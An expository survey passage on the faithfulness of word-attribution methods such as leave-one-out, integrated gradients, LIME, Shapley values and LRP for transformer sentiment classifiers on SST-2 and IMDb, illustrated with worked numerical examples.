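# Faithfulness of word-level and feature-level explanations of text sentiment classifiers

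## Sentiment classifiers, word-level explanations and what faithfulness means

A sentiment classifier is a program that takes a text, such as a film review, and outputs a label, usually positive or negative, with a probability. Most classifiers in recent research are neural networks, whose behaviour depends on millions of learned numbers. Inspecting those numbers does not show why a review was labelled negative. Explanation methods are meant to provide the reason. Some score each word by how far it pushed the prediction up or down. Others pick out a few words as the reason, or name features inside the network. An explanation is faithful if it matches what the classifier did with the text. Faithfulness is difficult to check, partly because an explanation can agree with a reader's own view of the review and still be wrong about the classifier.

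### SST-2 and IMDb

Most of the experiments use one of two collections of English film reviews. One, SST-2, consists of single sentences. It comes from *Recursive Deep Models for Semantic Compositionality Over a Sentiment Treebank* (Socher, Perelygin and colleagues, 2013), which took 11,855 sentences from reviews on Rotten Tomatoes and broke them into 215,154 phrases. Three people rated each phrase on a slider from very negative to very positive. SST-2 leaves out the neutral sentences and labels the rest positive or negative, with 6,920 sentences for training, 872 for development and 1,821 for testing.

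*GLUE* (Wang, Singh and colleagues, 2018), a suite of nine language tasks, includes the two-way (positive or negative) version of the Stanford Sentiment Treebank under the name SST-2. It lists 67,000 training items, but the treebank has fewer than 12,000 sentences, so that figure must count phrases as well. Two papers that report results "on SST-2" may therefore have trained their classifiers on quite different data, one on whole sentences only and the other on phrases too.

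The IMDb dataset, which Andrew Maas and colleagues at Stanford published in 2011 as the *Large Movie Review Dataset*, contains 25,000 whole reviews for training and 25,000 for testing. According to the README in Hugging Face's copy of version 1.0, negative reviews have a rating of 4 or less out of 10 and positive reviews have 7 or more, so neither class includes lukewarm reviews. No film has more than 30 reviews, and no film appears in both the training and test sets, so a classifier gains little by memorising words that belong to one film. It could still gain by memorising actors' names, since the same actor appears in many films.

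### A classifier whose explanation is exact

The easiest classifier to explain is a logistic regression on a bag of words. "Bag of words" means that the program counts how often each word occurs and throws the order away. Training assigns one weight to every word in the vocabulary. To classify a review, the program adds up the weights of its words and a constant, the bias. The sum is the log-odds, the logarithm of the probability of positive divided by the probability of negative:

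log-odds = bias + sum over words of (count × weight)

probability of positive = 1 / (1 + e^(−log-odds))

For the invented review "dull plot, wonderful acting", a bias of +0.1 and the weights below give log-odds of 0.1 − 1.5 − 0.2 + 2.1 + 0.1 = 0.6, or a probability of 0.65. The classifier labels the review positive, without much confidence.

| Word | Weight | Log-odds without the word | Probability without the word |
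| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| dull | −1.5 | 2.1 | 0.89 |
| plot | −0.2 | 0.8 | 0.69 |
| wonderful | +2.1 | −1.5 | 0.18 |
| acting | +0.1 | 0.5 | 0.62 |

The column of weights is an attribution, which *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) describes as a vector that distributes credit or blame for one prediction among the input's features. The classifier adds these same weights to compute its prediction, so deleting "wonderful" lowers the log-odds by 2.1 in this and every other review that contains the word once.

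This holds only on the log-odds scale. Deleting "wonderful" lowers the example's probability from 0.65 to 0.18, but the same deletion in a glowing review with log-odds of 5 lowers the probability only from 0.99 to 0.95.

This clarity requires a word to have the same weight everywhere, and no single weight works for "not". For "not good" to score as negative, the weight of "not" must be negative and larger in size than the weight of "good". But for "not terrible" to score as milder than "terrible", the weight of "not" must be positive.

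Socher and colleagues tested how classifiers handle negation, using 21 positive sentences and their negations. A naive Bayes classifier that counted words and word pairs switched from positive to negative for four of the sentences (19.0%). Their own neural network, which combines words step by step along the grammatical structure, did so for fifteen (71.4%). The gap was much smaller on ordinary test sentences, where naive Bayes reached 83.1% accuracy and the network 85.4%. Counting words gets most reviews right, so a list of scored words can look like a sensible account of a far more complicated model even if that model works differently.

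### Why a transformer has no such list

Nearly all the classifiers in later sections are transformers, the type of network behind BERT and GPT-2. A transformer goes from text to label in these steps:

1. A tokenizer cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and a lookup table turns each token into a vector, its embedding. At this stage "good" has the same embedding in every review, apart from information about its position.
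2. Attention heads mix the vectors. For each position, a head computes a set of weights over the positions available to it and adds a weighted mixture of their contents to the vector there. In "not good", the vector at "good" now also holds information about "not".
3. A small feed-forward network transforms the vector at each position and adds the result back in. The model then repeats the mixing and the transforming, layer after layer.
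4. A classification head takes one final vector and computes a number for each label. The difference between the two numbers is the log-odds.

In *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025) turned GPT-2 into a classifier of film reviews. They write the output of one layer as x′ = x + a + m, where x holds the layer's input vectors, a is the sum of the attention heads' outputs, and m is the feed-forward network's output. Their classification head is GPT-2's ordinary output layer, restricted to two label tokens. The log-odds of the positive label are h · (W₊ − W₋), where h is the final vector and W₊ and W₋ are the weights for the positive and negative labels.

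The last step of a transformer classifier is a logistic regression, but its inputs are the hundreds of coordinates of h, each of which depends on the whole review. We can calculate the exact contribution of every coordinate and still not know how much the word "wonderful" contributed.

There may be no single correct way to score each word's contribution. When a classifier labels a review negative because it contains "not good", the two words produce the effect together. A list with one score per word has to divide that effect between "not" and "good", and nothing in the network determines how. Highlighting words in proportion to their scores assumes that some words matter more than others and that their contributions are independent. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) calls this the linearity assumption, without endorsing it.

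*Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) attributes the difficulty to training. The standard training objective rewards only correct predictions, so it does not push the vectors to divide into meaningful parts. It also does not define what the model would output if a word were absent, since the word could be deleted, masked or replaced with a neutral word, and these can produce different outputs. Sarpong and Commey conclude that every attribution method relies on assumptions of this kind.

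### Faithfulness, plausibility and accuracy

Jacovi and Goldberg use "faithfulness" for how accurately an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning process, and "plausibility" for how convincing the explanation is to people. Both are separate from the classifier's accuracy, which measures whether its labels are right. For example, a classifier may label a positive review negative because of an actor's name. An explanation that highlights the name looks absurd, but it is faithful, and a developer needs it to understand why the label is wrong.

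Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that people should not judge whether an explanation is faithful, because anyone who already knew how the model worked would not need the explanation. They also say that evaluators should not compare explanations with human-provided answers, because those answers reflect what the model ought to do.

Explanations can improve users' performance without being faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the classifier is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would do better at their task because the more convincing highlights would accompany correct labels, even though every highlight would be unfaithful.

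They also argue against treating faithfulness as a yes-or-no property. An explanation simplifies the model, so a critic can always find some input on which the two differ. They propose asking how faithful a method is for a given model, task or group of inputs, and suggest that a method might fail on question answering but be good enough for the sentiment of film reviews. On that view, a result for BERT on SST-2 is established only for that model and dataset, and somebody has to check whether it carries over to long reviews or to another model.

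Researchers agree on the definition of faithfulness but not on how to measure it. The thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still describes faithfulness as an open validation problem, because researchers can test it only through proxies that rest on different assumptions.

### A highlight that looks right

An explanation can look good and still be far from the cause of a decision. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution*, illustrate this with an invented case in which a classifier is given the review "Interesting movie about the history of Iran, only disappointed that it's so short." The classifier has a selector, which picks out some of the words, and a predictor, which assigns the label from those words alone. During training, the selector has learned to pick the kind of words that people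 would highlight.

Now suppose that "Iran" occurs mostly in negative reviews in the training data, and that its presence causes the selector to classify the review internally as negative rather than positive. The selector then passes on "disappointed", and the predictor outputs negative. "Disappointed" fits a negative label, and a human annotator might well have marked it.

The highlight is faithful by the usual standard for such two-part classifiers, since the predictor had no other input, but it is also misleading. If the film had been about the history of Portugal, the selector might have passed "interesting" to the predictor, which would then have classified the review as positive. A user who sees only the highlighted word cannot tell this.

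### Three claims behind a highlighted word

Part of the trouble is that a highlighted word can stand for at least three different claims about the classifier:

- **Change:** without this word, or with another in its place, the output would have been different.
- **Sufficiency:** this word alone is enough to produce the output.
- **Mechanism:** the internal steps that led to the output made use of this word in a particular way.

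The distinction hardly matters for the logistic regression. Take any group of words in a review labelled positive and call their total weight T. Keeping only those words gives log-odds of bias + T, and removing them gives the original log-odds minus T. A group with a larger T therefore does better on both tests, and the weights are also what the model uses to compute its prediction.

In a model where words interact, a word can be enough to produce a label even though deleting it changes nothing. For example, if a classifier outputs positive whenever a review contains "wonderful" or "superb", and a review contains both, deleting either word leaves the label positive. The reverse can happen with "not bad", where deleting "not" flips the label, but "not" on its own would not have produced the original label.

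Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove that the standard measures of faithfulness can conflict. They compare comprehensiveness, which is based on removing the highlighted words, sufficiency, which is based on keeping only those words, and a measure of how well an explanation's scores predict changes in the output. For each pair of measures, there are cases where the two measures rank the same two explanations in opposite order. They attribute this to the general definition of faithfulness, which leaves open which claim is being evaluated, rather than to measurement error. They argue that evaluators must therefore justify their choice by what the explanation is for.

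Claims about mechanism need different evidence from claims about change and sufficiency, which concern only inputs and outputs. Two networks could in principle give identical outputs for every possible review while computing them differently. Jacovi and Goldberg found that some tests in the literature implicitly assume otherwise, namely that two models make the same predictions if and only if they use the same reasoning process. This is a strong assumption for networks with millions of weights.

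Madsen and colleagues instead include the model's mechanism in their definition of faithfulness. They require the variables in an explanation to be part of the model's computation, the scores to predict the effect of an intervention within a stated tolerance, and the model to have been trained to handle the altered inputs.

### What a developer needs when looking for a spurious cue

A spurious cue is a word or pattern that is correlated with a label in the training data but has no bearing on sentiment. Eshuijs and colleagues created such cues by putting one actor's name into some positive IMDb reviews and another's into some negative ones, about 0.3% of the training set in total, and then trained GPT-2 on the result. The classifier labelled 69.9% of negative test reviews correctly when they kept their original names, but only 33.4% when they contained the name planted in positive reviews.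 The name planted in negative reviews lowered accuracy on positive reviews from 84.1% to 54.3%. When they planted names in 1% of the training set, the classifier mislabelled every review with a mismatched name.

In one of Shanklin and colleagues' example reviews, a viewer begins "excitedly" to watch a film with Morgan Freeman and then dozes off. Suppose a classifier labels this review positive because of the actor's name, but an explanation method highlights "excitedly". The explanation is plausible, so the developer concludes that the classifier missed the change in sentiment at "but", collects more reviews with that structure and retrains it. The classifier would still rely on the actor's name. Shanklin and colleagues say one reason to require faithfulness is that an unfaithful explanation can hide the source of an error and misdirect the attempt to correct it.

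Outside such experiments, nobody knows in advance which cue the classifier uses. *CoBA* (2025) reports that integrated gradients, one of the scoring methods, ranked the name "Nancy" as the most important word for BERT on IMDb data. This could mean either that BERT relied on the name or that the score is wrong.

A model need not use every correlation in its training data, so counting how often "Nancy" occurs in positive reviews would not show whether a classifier relies on the name. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) shows this on MNLI, a dataset about whether one sentence follows from another rather than about sentiment. The odds of the label "contradiction" were ten times higher when the first sentence contained "always" or "every" and the second contained "never" or "no", but neither BERT nor its successor RoBERTa depended on this pattern.

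Ravuru and Srivastava found ten word patterns in each of two sentiment datasets, SST-2 and IMDb, that were strongly associated with a label, with an average odds ratio of about five. Thirteen of the twenty patterns occurred often enough to test. For these, they used a language model to remove the pattern from the texts while keeping the meaning. BERT's probability for the associated label changed by less than 0.01 on average, and no pattern had a significant effect.

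The test suggests that BERT did not depend on those particular words, although it covers only one training run. It does not prove that BERT ignores sentiment words, because each rewrite had to preserve the sentiment and so would normally replace a deleted word of praise with another.

The corresponding test for "Nancy" is to swap the name for another and see whether the label changes. This tests a claim about change, but a developer who wants to repair the network without retraining it also needs to know the mechanism, and that knowledge is usually partial. For example, Eshuijs and colleagues took the activity that a planted name caused in a few components and copied it into a run with a random name. This reproduced 57% of the accuracy loss on positive reviews.

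## How word scores are computed

A two-word review is enough to show how differently the methods divide a joint effect between words. Suppose a classifier gives these outputs:

| Text | Log-odds of positive |
| --- | --- |
| (empty) | 0 |
| not | −0.5 |
| bad | −2 |
| not bad | +1 |

If "not" and "bad" acted independently, "not bad" would have log-odds of −2.5. Its actual log-odds are +1, so the combination adds 3.5 that neither word produces alone. The methods differ mainly in how they assign this 3.5.

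### Leave-one-out

The most direct method removes one word, runs the classifier again and subtracts:

score of word i = f(text) − f(text without word i)

Here f is the log-odds, and each word's score is how much f falls when only that word is deleted. "Not" scores 1 − (−2) = +3 and "bad" scores 1 − (−0.5) = +1.5. Both are positive because deleting either word turns a positive review into a negative one. The scores add up to 4.5 rather than 1 because each deletion removes the same interaction, worth 3.5, so the method counts it twice.

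Redundant words, such as "wonderful" and "superb" in the earlier example, cause the opposite error: leave-one-out gives both of them zero.

In *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*, Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016) erased words from the input to recurrent networks trained on the Stanford Sentiment Treebank. They scored each word by the relative change in the log-likelihood of the correct label, so a negative score meant that the network did better without the word. In the positive sentence "skip work to see it at the first opportunity", "skip" scored −0.83. This score is useful for finding errors, but it requires the correct label and measures support for that label rather than for the one the network chose.

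Leave-one-out takes n + 1 runs of the model for a text of n words. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) calls this prohibitive for modern models. That seems too strong for BERT on a single review, where a few hundred short runs are practical, but the computing time adds up over a whole test set or with a much larger model.

### Gradients and gradient times input

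A gradient measures how fast the output changes when an input changes by a tiny amount. One backward pass through the network computes it for every coordinate of every token's embedding, at about the cost of one or two ordinary runs. Gradient times input multiplies each coordinate of the gradient by the matching coordinate of the embedding and adds up the products:

score of token i = sum over coordinates of (embedding × gradient)

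If the network were linear, this would be exactly how much the model's output falls when the token's embedding is set to zero. The zero vector therefore represents the absent word, though the method never runs the model on it.

The four log-odds above do not determine a gradient, because a word is either in a text or not. Let a and b be the strengths of "not" and "bad", each running from 0 to 1, and suppose the network computes

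f(a, b) = −0.5a − 2b + 3.5ab

This function reproduces all four outputs. At a = b = 1, its slopes are −0.5 + 3.5 = 3 and −2 + 3.5 = 1.5. These equal the leave-one-out scores because the function is linear in each word when the other is held fixed.

Real networks are nonlinear, and a gradient taken where the output has leveled off can miss an important word. Sarpong and Commey give the example f(x) = 1 − e^(−5x). Moving x from 0 to 1 raises the output by 0.993, but the slope at x = 1 is only 0.034, so gradient times input gives x a score near zero.

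### Integrated gradients

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, proposed averaging the gradient along a path instead of taking it at the end. The user picks a baseline x′, an input meant to carry no information, and moves in a straight line from there to the real input x:

score of coordinate i = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂f/∂xᵢ (x′ + α(x − x′)) dα

The scores sum to f(x) − f(x′), a property called completeness. In the curved example above, the integral gives the full 0.993. For "not bad" with a baseline of (0, 0), both strengths rise together from 0 to 1. The average slope for "not" is −0.5 + 1.75 = +1.25, and for "bad" it is −2 + 1.75 = −0.25. Each word gets half of the interaction, and the scores sum to 1.

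In practice, a program replaces the integral with a sum. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 gradient computations are usually enough, and they recommend checking that the scores add up to the difference in output. In *Application of integrated gradients explainability to sociopsychological semantic markers*, Aghababaei, Nikadon and colleagues (2025) settled on 300 for a RoBERTa model that rates a text's "agency" (how goal-directed it is). This took 0.45 seconds per short tweet.

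A less obvious difficulty is that the scores depend on points along the path that are not texts. Suppose the network had computed −0.5a − 2b + 3.5ab² instead. It would output the same log-odds for the empty text, "not", "bad" and "not bad", but integrated gradients would give +0.67 to "not" and +0.33 to "bad". The score for "bad" would change sign even though no test on actual texts could distinguish the two networks. Sundararajan and colleagues prove that networks with identical outputs get identical scores, a property they call implementation invariance, but the outputs must be identical for every possible vector, including the many that correspond to no word.

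### LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, fit a surrogate, a small linear model that imitates the classifier near one input. Their method, LIME, goes as follows:

1. Make N copies of the text and drop a random set of words from each.
2. Run the classifier on every copy.
3. Weight each copy by its closeness to the original, using exp(−D²/σ²), where D is the cosine distance for text and σ sets how quickly the weight falls off.
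4. Choose at most K words and fit a linear model that predicts the classifier's outputs from which words are present, minimising the weighted squared error.

The word scores are the fitted coefficients, the short list of word weights that best imitates the classifier on these cut-down copies. Computing them takes N runs of the classifier, and the original paper gives a timing for N = 5,000. LIME treats a word as present or absent in the whole text, so two occurrences of "good" share one score, even if one of them follows "not".

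The weighting, which users rarely report, decides whether "bad" in "not bad" counts for or against the positive label. If all four versions of the phrase count equally, the best linear fit gives +1.25 to "not" and −0.25 to "bad". With weights of 1 for the full text, 0.5 for each single word and 0.1 for the empty text, the fit gives +2.3 and +0.8. As the weight of the empty text shrinks to zero, the coefficients approach the leave-one-out scores of +3 and +1.5.

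The coefficients need not add up to the classifier's output either. Under equal weights, the surrogate has an intercept of −0.875 and predicts 0.125 for "not bad", but the classifier outputs 1. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that there may be no faithful linear explanation if the classifier is strongly non-linear even near the input. They suggest measuring the surrogate's fit on the sampled copies and showing it to the user, which would reveal the poor fit in this example.

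### Shapley values

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide a joint payoff among players. For a classifier, the players are the words. Start with the empty text, add the words one at a time in some order, and credit each word with the change it causes:

| Order of adding | Credit to "not" | Credit to "bad" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "not", then "bad" | −0.5 | +1.5 |
| "bad", then "not" | +3 | −2 |
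| Average | +1.25 | −0.25 |

The order concerns only which words are present, and the words keep their places in the sentence. The average over all orders is the Shapley value, which answers the question "how much does this word change the output on average, if the others arrive at random?" As a formula, for n words,

φᵢ = Σ over sets S without i of [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

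where v(S) is the output when only the words in S are present. The scores sum to the output for the full text minus the output for the empty one, because the credits in every single order do.

Computing exact Shapley values for a sentence of n words requires running the classifier on all 2ⁿ subsets of those words, which is four runs for "not bad" and 1,048,576 for a twenty-word sentence. Sampling random word orders gives an unbiased estimate whose variance is inversely proportional to the number of orders sampled.

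Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, found another route. They prove that LIME's regression returns exact Shapley values if it covers every subset, drops the limit on the number of words and uses a particular set of weights:

weight of a subset of size s = (n − 1) / [ C(n, s) × s × (n − s) ]

C(n, s) is the number of subsets of that size. For six words, a subset of one or five words gets a weight of 0.167 and a subset of three gets 0.028. The empty and full texts get infinite weight, which forces the scores to add up correctly. LIME's ordinary settings give high weight only to nearly complete texts and do not return Shapley values. Kernel SHAP, Lundberg and Lee's practical version, runs the regression on a sample of subsets.

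*Explaining Sentiment Analysis*, an example in the documentation of the Python package shapiq, uses a DistilBERT classifier trained on IMDb and the text "I really loved this amazing film". The program replaces absent words with the mask token, shifts the scale so that the fully masked text has a value of 0, and allows 50 of the 64 possible evaluations. "Amazing" gets 0.156, "loved" 0.147 and "really" 0.137, while "this" gets −0.019. The six scores sum to 0.472, the value for the full text. "Really" gets nearly as much as "loved", though it expresses no opinion alone. Some of its credit may come from strengthening "loved", which a single score per word cannot show.

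### Propagation methods

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts from the output and works backward. Each neuron holds an amount of "relevance" and passes it to its inputs in proportion to what they contributed. In a linear layer, if input i contributes zᵢⱼ to neuron j, then

Rᵢ = Σⱼ [ zᵢⱼ / (Σₖ zₖⱼ + ε) ] × Rⱼ

with a small ε, given the same sign as the sum, to prevent division by zero. A neuron with inputs of +3 and −1 and a relevance of 2 passes back +3 and −1. The answer concerns the computation that took place: how much of this output flowed from each token, according to the rules? LRP removes no words. Lundberg and Lee note, however, that it is equivalent to comparing every neuron with a reference activation of zero, so there is a hidden baseline. The cost is one forward and one backward pass.

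Attention needs a further rule because it multiplies the attention weights by the contents they mix (the "values"), and both depend on the text. CP-LRP, one version of the method, treats the weights as constants and sends all the relevance to the values. AttnLRP, a later version, splits the relevance equally between the weights and the values, then passes the weights' half back through the softmax, which converts raw attention scores into weights.

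Suppose that the 3.5ab in the example is such a product, with "not" setting the attention weight and "bad" supplying the value. An even split again gives "not" +1.25 and "bad" −0.25. Holding the weight constant gives the whole 3.5 to "bad", so "bad" scores +1.5 and "not" scores −0.5. "Not" gets a negative score even though it made the review positive, because its positive influence came entirely from its effect on the attention weight.

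Splitting relevance equally between multiplied inputs also has a flaw, which You et al. show with the product 2 × 3 × 4 = 24. The relevances are 6, 6 and 12 if the network multiplies 2 by 3 first, but 12, 6 and 6 if it multiplies 3 by 4 first. The function is the same in both cases, and leave-one-out gives each input 24. AttnLRP's scores can therefore depend on how a programmer grouped a multiplication.

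You et al. also compared both versions, CP-LRP and AttnLRP, with leave-one-out for BERT on SST and IMDb. CP-LRP's scores correlated better with leave-one-out, mainly because of the middle and late layers, but AttnLRP does better on tests that insert or delete words in order of score.

*A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (Arras, Puri and colleagues, 2025) points out that LRP's scores sum exactly to the output only if all of the model's biases (the constants its layers add) are zero, because biases absorb some of the relevance. It also points out that AttnLRP's softmax rule does not conserve relevance. The loss can be large in image transformers. *HiLRP* (2026) reports that AttnLRP retained 29% of the relevance in these models and CP-LRP 82%.

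DecompX works forward instead. Modarressi, Fayyaz and colleagues (2023), in *DecompX*, split the vector at each position into one part per input token and carry the parts through the network separately:

1. Attention mixes the parts using the weights from the ordinary run, which stay fixed.
2. Each bias vector is divided among the tokens, with larger shares for the parts that align with it most strongly.
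3. Normalisation scales all the parts by the standard deviation of the whole vector.
4. In the feed-forward network, a straight line through the origin replaces each activation function, with a slope equal to the function's actual output divided by its input.
5. The classification head converts the parts into contributions to each label.

For each label, the contributions sum to the model's score. Subtracting the negative label's contributions from the positive label's gives scores for the log-odds. This takes a single pass but requires storing a vector for every pair of tokens.

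The straight line in step 4 keeps the total correct but can hide a word's effect. For example, if a neuron turns negative inputs into 0 and receives +2 from one word and −3 from another, it outputs 0. The slope is then 0, so neither word gets any score through this neuron, even though it would have output 2 without the second word.

### The same review, scored by every method

| Method | "not" | "bad" | Sum | Stand-in for an absent word | Cost for n words |
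| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Leave-one-out | +3 | +1.5 | 4.5 | deletion, mask or other text | n + 1 runs |
| Gradient × input | +3 | +1.5 | 4.5 | zero vector, by extrapolation | 1 forward, 1 backward pass |
| Integrated gradients | +1.25 | −0.25 | 1 | baseline vector | about 20–300 passes each way |
| LIME (weights 1, 0.5, 0.1) | +2.3 | +0.8 | 3.1 | deletion | N runs, often thousands |
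| Shapley values | +1.25 | −0.25 | 1 | deletion, mask or an average | 2ⁿ runs, or a sample |
| LRP, even split | +1.25 | −0.25 | 1 | none (implicit zero) | 1 forward, 1 backward pass |
| LRP or DecompX, attention fixed | −0.5 | +1.5 | 1 | none | 1 pass, plus 1 backward for LRP |

Leave-one-out and Shapley values give "bad" opposite signs in this review, and both are correct. The leave-one-out score is positive because deleting "bad" lowers the log-odds. The Shapley value is negative because adding "bad" lowers the log-odds on average, when "not" is still absent half the time. The leave-one-out score is the one a developer needs to find the edit that flips the label, while the Shapley value is better for seeing how "bad" tends to affect the log-odds, with or without "not".

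Sarpong and Commey cite Krishna and colleagues, who compared six attribution methods on four tasks and found a median rank correlation below 0.5 between two explanations of the same prediction (1 would mean the same order, 0 no relation). Sarpong and Commey conclude that disagreement reveals something about the model only if the methods share their baseline, path and other settings. This condition is slightly too strict, because leave-one-out and the Shapley value would agree if words did not interact, so a gap between them under the same removal rule shows that the words do interact. In the example, leave-one-out exceeds the Shapley value by 1.75 for both words, which is half of the interaction.

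### How the baseline changes the ranking

Every word score depends on what the text is compared with. If leave-one-out replaces "bad" with "good" instead of deleting it, and "not good" has log-odds of −2.5, then "bad" scores +3.5, which is higher than the +3 for "not". Integrated gradients scores also depend on the comparison text, called the baseline. With a baseline that keeps "not" and lacks only "bad", "not" scores 0 and "bad" scores +1.5, which reverses the order in the table.

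The definition of a word's absence can change how words are ranked, even in logistic regression on a bag of words, where the weights are fully visible. Lundberg and Lee define absence by averaging over the data, and for a linear model with independent features the score becomes weight × (count − average count). Suppose one word has a weight of 1.0 and occurs 0.9 times in an average review, and another has a weight of 0.5 and occurs 0.01 times. In a review containing each word once, deletion gives the first word a score of 1.0 and the second 0.5, while comparison with the average review gives them 0.1 and 0.495, reversing their order.

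Independence is a poor assumption for text, since the words near "not" are not drawn at random from the vocabulary. The alternative is to average over words that could plausibly fill the gap given the rest of the sentence. This avoids nonsensical sentences, but it changes what the score measures and requires a second model to supply the replacement words.

For integrated gradients on text, Sundararajan and colleagues recommend a baseline of all-zero embeddings. They concede that this corresponds to no real input, but justify it by saying that training tends to give unimportant words small vectors. Aghababaei and colleagues compared this baseline with the mask token's embedding, the padding token's embedding and the mean of all embeddings. They used their agency model on tweets, personal stories and sentences from IMDb. Averaged over many texts, the four baselines did about equally well on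 comprehensiveness and sufficiency, with the mask token slightly but consistently worst. This suggests that the choice of baseline matters little on average, but it does not show that the baselines rank the words of any particular text in the same order.

### From a vector to one number

Gradients come as a vector for each token, and somebody has to choose how to shrink it to a single score. Common choices are the dot product with the embedding (gradient times input), the L1 norm, which adds up the absolute sizes of the coordinates, and the L2 norm, which is the vector's length. Here are three invented tokens, each with the embedding (1, 1):

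| Token | Gradient | Dot product | L1 norm | L2 norm |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | (3, 0) | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| B | (2, 2) | 4 | 4 | 2.8 |
| C | (4, −4) | 0 | 8 | 5.7 |

The dot product ranks the tokens B, A, C; the L1 norm ranks them C, B, A; and the L2 norm ranks them C, A, B. A norm measures how sensitive the output is to any small change in the token's vector, and it is never negative, so it cannot show which label the token supports. The dot product has a sign, but large positive and negative contributions can cancel, as they do for token C.

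Modarressi and colleagues cite a 2022 evaluation in which none of the usual summaries was consistently better than the others. Arras and colleagues tried the L1 norm and the squared L2 norm and reported whichever did better on their benchmark, which someone explaining a single review cannot do.

Norms also cause a problem in methods that split internal vectors into parts. Modarressi and colleagues observe that replacing the classification head would not change scores based on the norms of a final vector's parts, even though it could reverse every label. DecompX therefore passes the parts through the head.

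Preparing the scores for display can change them again. When the tokenizer splits a word, Aghababaei and colleagues add the scores of its pieces. They also found that "not" receives most of the score in phrases such as "not lazy", so they merge it with the word it negates. They then set to zero any score whose sign conflicts with the overall prediction. This makes the display easier to read, but in the "not bad" example it would remove the −0.25 for "bad", and the remaining score would no longer sum to the output.

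### Why agreement proves little

Several methods can highlight the same words because they share a convention, so their agreement is not independent evidence that those words matter. In the table above, integrated gradients, Shapley values and LRP with an even split give exactly the same scores because each divides the interaction equally between the words.

Some agreements between methods are mathematically guaranteed. Sarpong and Commey list several. For example, one common form of LRP reduces to gradient times input in a network that has no biases and uses only ReLU activations, which set negative values to zero. Finding the same top words with both methods on such a network would add no evidence.

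Methods for scoring words in transformers often treat attention weights as constants. CP-LRP and DecompX both do this, as does ALTI-Logit, a related method that Arras and colleagues compare with LRP. All three can miss a word that affects the output by redirecting attention, and they tend to miss the same words. Likewise, leave-one-out, LIME and Kernel SHAP may all query the classifier on texts full of mask tokens. If the classifier reacts oddly to such texts, all three sets of scores are affected.

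Agreement between methods is stronger evidence when they are likely to fail in different ways. If integrated gradients and gradient times input both give "Nancy" the highest score in a film review, both scores may be high because the word's embedding is unusually large. Swapping "Nancy" for another name and rerunning the classifier is a much better check, since it uses neither gradients nor a zero baseline.

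## What formal results say about one score per word

In the "not bad" example, deleting "not" lowers the log-odds by 3 and deleting "bad" lowers them by 1.5, but deleting both words lowers them by only 1. No list with one score per word can predict all three effects. The best compromise, 1.83 for "not" and 0.33 for "bad", misses every effect by about 1.17, which is more than the log-odds of the phrase.

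Formal results suggest that one score per word can fail to describe a classifier in cases beyond negation, although they prove less about real classifiers than the papers' titles imply. If negation is a special case and the effects of other words mostly add up, a list of scores would still describe most reviews well.

### Why attention averages instead of adding

Leemann, Fastowski and colleagues (2024) prove in *Attention Mechanisms Don't Learn Additive Models* that a single-layer transformer, whatever its parameters, cannot reproduce an additive model on all texts up to a given length. An additive model gives each token a weight, which may depend on the token's position, and adds up the weights and a constant. The only exceptions are additive models whose output is constant or depends on the first token alone.

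The proof uses texts that repeat one word. Suppose an additive model gives "great" a weight of 1.5 and has a constant of 0. Its log-odds are 1.5 for "great", 3 for "great great" and 4.5 for "great great great". A transformer without position information handles the same texts as follows:

1. Every copy of "great" has the same embedding, so an attention head computes the same value vector v for each copy.
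2. The copies also get equal raw attention scores. The softmax turns these into weights that sum to one: 1 for a single copy, ½ each for two, ⅓ each for three.
3. The head outputs the weighted average, which is v for one copy, ½v + ½v = v for two, and v again for three.
4. The rest of the network receives the same input each time, so the log-odds never change.

Adding more heads or layers doesn't change the result. The argument applies to each head separately. It also applies to each later layer, because after the first layer every position holds the same vector, whatever the length of the text. The argument also holds for GPT-2, where a position attends only to itself and earlier positions, because those weights also sum to one.

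The proof leaves out position information and treats BERT's classification token, which the tokenizer puts in front of every text, as an ordinary token. The second simplification matters because, with the classification token in front and equal attention to every token, "great" gets half the weight when it occurs once, two thirds when it occurs twice and three quarters when it occurs three times. The head's output therefore changes with the number of copies, and later layers could in principle recover that number.

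Leemann and colleagues reply that a network of realistic size cannot undo the softmax, because there are far more possible texts than it could represent. This claim seems too strong, because the network could multiply the average weight of the words by the length of the text, without needing a separate answer for each text. A feed-forward network can approximate multiplication over a limited range. Experiments would be needed to find out whether trained classifiers do anything like this.

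The theorem does not directly cover LIME or Kernel SHAP explanations, because it concerns one fixed list of weights for all texts and these methods produce a new list for every review. The proof also depends on changing the length of the text. Masking words instead of deleting them keeps the length the same, and a head that attends equally to all tokens, including masks, then does add up one contribution per word.

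### What trained transformers do

Leemann and colleagues built an artificial dataset from ten words with known weights, such as +1.5 for "perfect" and −1.5 for "worst", to test whether transformers learn to add the weights. Texts averaged 15 words, and the sum of the weights set the probability of a positive label. Small fully connected networks learned the sum fairly well. BERT, DistilBERT (a smaller version of BERT) and GPT-2 gave almost the same output no matter how many times "perfect" was repeated, and adding layers made no difference.

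Random training texts almost never consist of one repeated word, so this test partly measures how the models handle unfamiliar input. A comparison on 10,000 new, ordinary texts avoids this problem. The best additive imitation of a two-layer BERT had a mean squared error of 0.28 in log-odds, compared with 0.10 for the alternative described below. For a one-layer GPT-2, the gap was much smaller, with errors of 0.20 and 0.17 respectively.

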